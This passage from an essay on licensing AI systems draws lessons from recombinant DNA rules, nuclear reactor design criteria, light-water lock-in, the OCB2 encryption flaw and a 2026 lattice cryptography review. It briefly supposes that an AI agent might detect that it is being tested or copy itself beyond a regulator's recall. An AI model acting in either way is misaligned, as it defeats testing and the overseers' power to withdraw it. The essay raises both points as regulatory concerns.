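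NIH had promised to keep strict conditions until scientists could better evaluate the risks, and it did. Specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that K-12, even with foreign DNA inside it, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH revised its guidelines in January 1979. In *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued the original rules, discusses going further and exempting experiments with K-12.

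The ordinary, stronger bacteria therefore came back into legal use. According to the University of Utah, most experiments with K-12 are now exempt from registration and review, provided, among other conditions, that the host does not contain certain plasmids that would let it pass DNA to other bacteria. Regulators were able to move from a list of approved organisms toward a ban on a named property because they had learned which property mattered.

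The rules changed because the danger looked smaller, not because researchers had learned to control a large danger. Researchers could also collect evidence about K-12 while the guidelines were in force, because most experiments continued under containment. An agent ban would stop most of the equivalent experiments.

The comparison with AI is also weak because customers for AI agents want the ability itself, so an agent too weak to survive outside a laboratory would be a poor product. Biologists wanted copies of a gene and did not much care how vigorous the bacterium was, so weakening it was little more than an inconvenience. An AI agent might also detect that it is being tested, which a bacterium or a fire door can't do.

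### Reactor feedback and Criterion 11

American nuclear regulations call for a particular physical property in every power reactor they cover. Each time a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last, the reactor's power stays steady. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. It is zero at steady power and positive when the chain reaction is growing.

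General Design Criterion 11 requires that, when reactivity suddenly rises while a reactor is producing power, the net effect of the reactor's prompt, built-in feedback "tends to compensate" for the rise. The physics of the core must counteract the rise before any operator or machine responds.

In most reactors the fastest part of this feedback comes from uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel and usually absorbs neutrons without splitting. When the fuel gets hotter, its atoms vibrate more and absorb neutrons across a wider range of speeds. A surge in power heats the fuel, so it absorbs more neutrons and the chain reaction slows. This happens almost instantly because the heat is produced in the fuel itself.

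Reactors cooled by ordinary water have a second kind of feedback. The water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium atoms. If the water expands or boils, it slows fewer neutrons and power falls.

A simple calculation shows why the direction of the feedback matters so much. Suppose a control rod slips and adds 0.3% to reactivity, and each degree of warming in the fuel changes reactivity by −0.003%. After the fuel has warmed by 100 degrees, the change is

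> 0.3% − (100 × 0.003%) = 0

and the surge stops. If each degree added 0.003% instead, the same warming would bring reactivity to 0.6%. That is close to the level at which power in a uranium reactor can multiply many times within a second.

Engineers can calculate these effects and then check them, for example by warming a new reactor slightly at low power and counting neutrons, so an inspector does not have to rely on the designer's claims. The criterion leaves the designer free to choose the fuel and the coolant. It combines the design and performance rules described earlier, because it specifies how the core must behave and requires that behaviour to come from the construction.

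The Atomic Energy Commission, which judged the physics of plant designs, adopted its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in 1971. The commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs a few years later. The criteria require applicants to submit the principal design criteria for their proposed plant and explain how its design relates to them. The commission therefore expected some argument over each application and did not treat its general criteria as complete instructions for a design.

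### Designs with positive feedback

A rule like this can exclude designs such as Canada's CANDU reactors. A large tank of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows the neutrons, while separate heavy water flows through tubes past the fuel to carry away heat. If the water in the tubes boils or leaks out, the water in the tank keeps slowing neutrons, and reactivity rises instead of falling.

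Whether this breaks Criterion 11 depends on how a regulator adds up the effects. The criterion concerns the net effect of prompt feedback at normal power, and a CANDU's fuel provides some feedback that counteracts a rise in reactivity. But in an accident that emptied the tubes, the net effect could be to increase reactivity. Canadian regulators accepted the design because it has two independent systems that can each shut the reactor down quickly. For a later version intended partly for the American market, the developer changed the coolant to ordinary water and altered the fuel so that losing coolant would slightly reduce reactivity. No CANDU power station has operated in the United States.

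The two countries disagreed about much the same thing as the critics and defenders of MIRI's treaty. Canada accepted evidence that operators could contain a dangerous tendency, while the American criterion required a core without it. Both approaches have a decent record. CANDU stations have run for more than fifty years without an accident caused by this tendency. But at Chernobyl in 1986, boiling water in the core increased reactivity, and the shutdown system that was meant to stop the surge made it worse at first.

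Alignment researchers haven't found an equivalent of the temperature measurement for AI. A comparable rule would need a quantity that inspectors could measure in a small or weak system, that determined whether the system would correct itself or run away, and that kept its sign as the system became more capable. Customers can also change an AI system's behaviour by adding scaffolding, whereas uranium absorbs neutrons the same way whoever owns the reactor.

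### How light water became the standard

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan attributed this to the US Navy's early investment rather than to safety rules. The Navy chose light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it, so light water had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors. By the time other designs were ready to compete, it was too well established to displace, even though many considered it inferior.

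Cowan's argument relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people use it. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100 units and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%. After 32 plants, which is five doublings, a new one costs

> 100 × 0.9^5 ≈ 59

A rival design might start at 90 and fall at the same rate, eventually reaching about 53. But its first buyer would pay 90 when light water was available for 59, so each buyer sensibly chooses light water and the better design never gets built. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since real nuclear plants have often become more expensive over time. Trained staff, existing suppliers and familiarity also favor the established design.

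Light-water reactors were already the dominant design when the criteria were written. Idaho National Laboratory's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Advanced (Non-Light Water) Reactors* (2014) says that the Atomic Energy Commission's successors inherited rules developed primarily for light-water reactors. An earlier review concluded that slightly more than half of these rules could apply to other types, and that regulators should modify or replace the rest. A company with a reactor cooled by helium or liquid metal therefore had to negotiate which rules applied to it and also show that it met them. This would have added to light water's lead, though Cowan's history suggests it would have led anyway.

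The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, has since tried to make room for other designs. Its *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* explains how applicants may adapt the old criteria. A newer set of regulations, Part 53, was in the federal code by July 2026. Under eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*, applicants can use analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or some combination of these to show that a safety feature works. Rival designs now have a clearer route to a licence, more than fifty years after regulators adopted the original criteria.

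Lock-in could help people who want an AI licence to last. If the first permitted design received a decade of investment while unlicensed designs received none, it might become good enough that few companies wanted to go back to them. This would narrow the performance gap that ARIA's model of two rivals depends on. But somebody would have to do as the Navy did and pay for the design before it was competitive. The investment would also entrench the design that theorists happened to understand first. If they later found a safer one, its developers would face the same problem as the builder of the 90-unit reactor.

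A regulator could reduce this risk by writing the conditions of the theorem into the rules instead of the features of the first design that met them, and by funding work on at least one alternative. But general conditions are harder for inspectors to check, and work on a second design would divide a small group of researchers.

### An encryption standard with a faulty proof

Engineers probably rely on proofs of safety more heavily in encryption than in any other field. OCB2 is a method for encrypting a message so that nobody without the secret key can read it or alter it unnoticed. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009.

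The proof gave a limit on an attacker's chance of success that was roughly σ²/2^128, where σ is the number of blocks of data that the attacker sees. Each block is 16 bytes. Even after 2^40 blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the limit would be

> (2^40)² / 2^128 = 2^−48

or about one in 280 trillion. In late 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an attack that works every time and needs only one short encrypted message.

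OCB2 hides each block by combining it with a secret mask, written Δ here. The symbol ⊕ means combining two blocks bit by bit, so that combining anything with the same block twice cancels out. E is an ordinary cipher with a secret key. The method uses the cipher in two slightly different ways on a block M:

> first way: Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M)
>
> second way: E(Δ ⊕ M)

If anyone applies both ways to the same block with the same mask, combining the two results reveals Δ, which was supposed to be secret. Rogaway knew this, and the proof required that this never happen. But OCB2 uses the first way for most of a message and the second for its last block, and an attacker can make the two use the same block and mask.

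The simplest attack takes a few lines. Let L be a secret block that depends on the key and on a number sent with the message. The masks are multiples of L in a special arithmetic where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let k be the fixed block OCB2 uses to record that the last block is full.

1. The sender encrypts a message with two blocks, k and B, which the attacker knows. The encrypted blocks are C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ k) and C₂ = B ⊕ E(4L ⊕ k).
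2. The attacker calculates B ⊕ C₂, which equals E(4L ⊕ k).
3. The attacker sends a new message with the same number and just one encrypted block, C₁ ⊕ k. As its tag, the code that is supposed to prove that nobody has tampered with it, the attacker uses B ⊕ C₂.
4. The receiver treats the single block as a last block and decrypts it with E(2L ⊕ k). The result is 2L ⊕ k.
5. The receiver calculates the correct tag, which is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ k). Since 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, this equals E(4L ⊕ k), exactly what the attacker sent.

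The receiver accepts a message that nobody with the key wrote. A longer key or a stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the attack does not require breaking the cipher. The decrypted block also contains 2L, and an attacker who learns 2L can then forge almost any message.

The error had survived for about 15 years in a well-known design. Two other cryptographers had published a proof that the OCB family was secure under weaker assumptions, and later accepted that they needed to reconsider their argument for OCB2. Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's original proof to learn from it when they noticed a small gap, which they first tried to repair because they believed the design was sound. Within three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had shown how to read encrypted messages as well as forge them.

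Here the mathematical model was adequate, but the proof skipped a condition that the design did not meet. In the battery example, the proof was valid and the world model was wrong. A program that checks every step would almost certainly have stopped at the skipped condition, so the verifier in ARIA's plan is a good answer to this kind of mistake. It is a less complete answer when the theorem's statement leaves out a condition. In 2023 a researcher found that OCB3, the successor to OCB2, can also fail if the number sent with each message is too short, because its proof relied on an unstated condition.

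### Withdrawing the approval

The committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), reacted quickly, announcing in January 2019 that OCB2 "should no longer be used". ISO/IEC's *Information security — Authenticated encryption* (2020), published in November 2020, formally removed OCB2 and kept the five other methods. ISO/IEC reviewed the new edition in 2026 and confirmed it.

Having five alternatives made the withdrawal much easier, because OCB2 users could switch to a method that the same body had already approved. The related methods OCB1 and OCB3 did not have the flaw either, and a repaired OCB2 would need only one extra operation per message, although it would not work with existing software. If an AI whitelist had a single entry, a regulator that found an error in the theory would have to either shut down every licensed system or let people use systems it no longer considered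 safe.

Finding the affected products was harder. Good encryption looks like random data, so nobody could tell from the outside which products used OCB2. Many of them were probably commercial, because patent claims had discouraged free software projects from adopting OCB2. A licensing office would need to know, before anything went wrong, where every licensed system was running. The fingerprints described earlier would help if the office kept a register of them.

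Both the original error and its correction came from ordinary academic work. Cryptographers had agreed on a definition of forgery and anybody could run the attack on a computer, so the standards committee did not have to settle what counted as a failure. People who disagree about whether an AI system has acted as intended may have no comparable demonstration. A broken cipher also stays where it is, whereas a regulator might not be able to recall an AI agent that had copied itself elsewhere while its licence was valid.

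### The lattice results of November 2026

A more recent case tested how quickly experts can review a standard when the theory behind it changes. Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so governments are moving to new methods. Several of these depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes the encryption faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

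On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new mathematical results, including a quantum attack on problems with this structure. Two weeks later, they published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the attack does not threaten the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Breaking even the weakest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks would need far fewer operations, and they are already infeasible in practice.

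The result still matters because it changes how fast the computation needed for an attack grows. If n is the size of each structured part, cryptographers had expected that computation to grow roughly exponentially, like 2^n. With the new attack, it grows more like n^(log n) when the number of parts is fixed. Leaving out all other factors, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 multiplies 2^n by 2^768, but it multiplies n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, by only 2^36. The standards avoid the worst of this because they keep n at 256 and add more parts for extra security. A reviewer might have withdrawn the standards after reading only the headline result, or ignored the result after looking only at how much computation an attack needs today.

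The panel recommended continuing the move to the new methods because the old ones are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they could support, to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace any one method quickly. It wanted standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, "even at some cost in efficiency", which is nearly the opposite of what happened with light-water reactors.

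On 3 December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to speed up their move away from the old ones. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST is also reassessing whether the old standards are still adequate and will soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring them.

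The process took an impressive seventeen days from private disclosure to official decision, and an AI licensing office would do well to copy parts of it. The discoverers gave experts advance notice, and a panel outside the government published its reasons before the agency decided. The panel also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost, so it had some of the same tools as the discoverers.

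An alignment theory would be harder to review in this way. The cryptographers could use a formula to calculate how much computation an attack on the standards' exact parameters would take, and they had decades of failed attacks for comparison. A new result about deceptive AI systems might show only that an assumption was less secure than people had thought, not how much more likely a licensed system was to do harm. The panel also asked AI companies to report which methods they had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had spent. Regulators could ask the same of anyone testing a permitted design, because a failed attack is useful evidence only if they know how much effort went into it.
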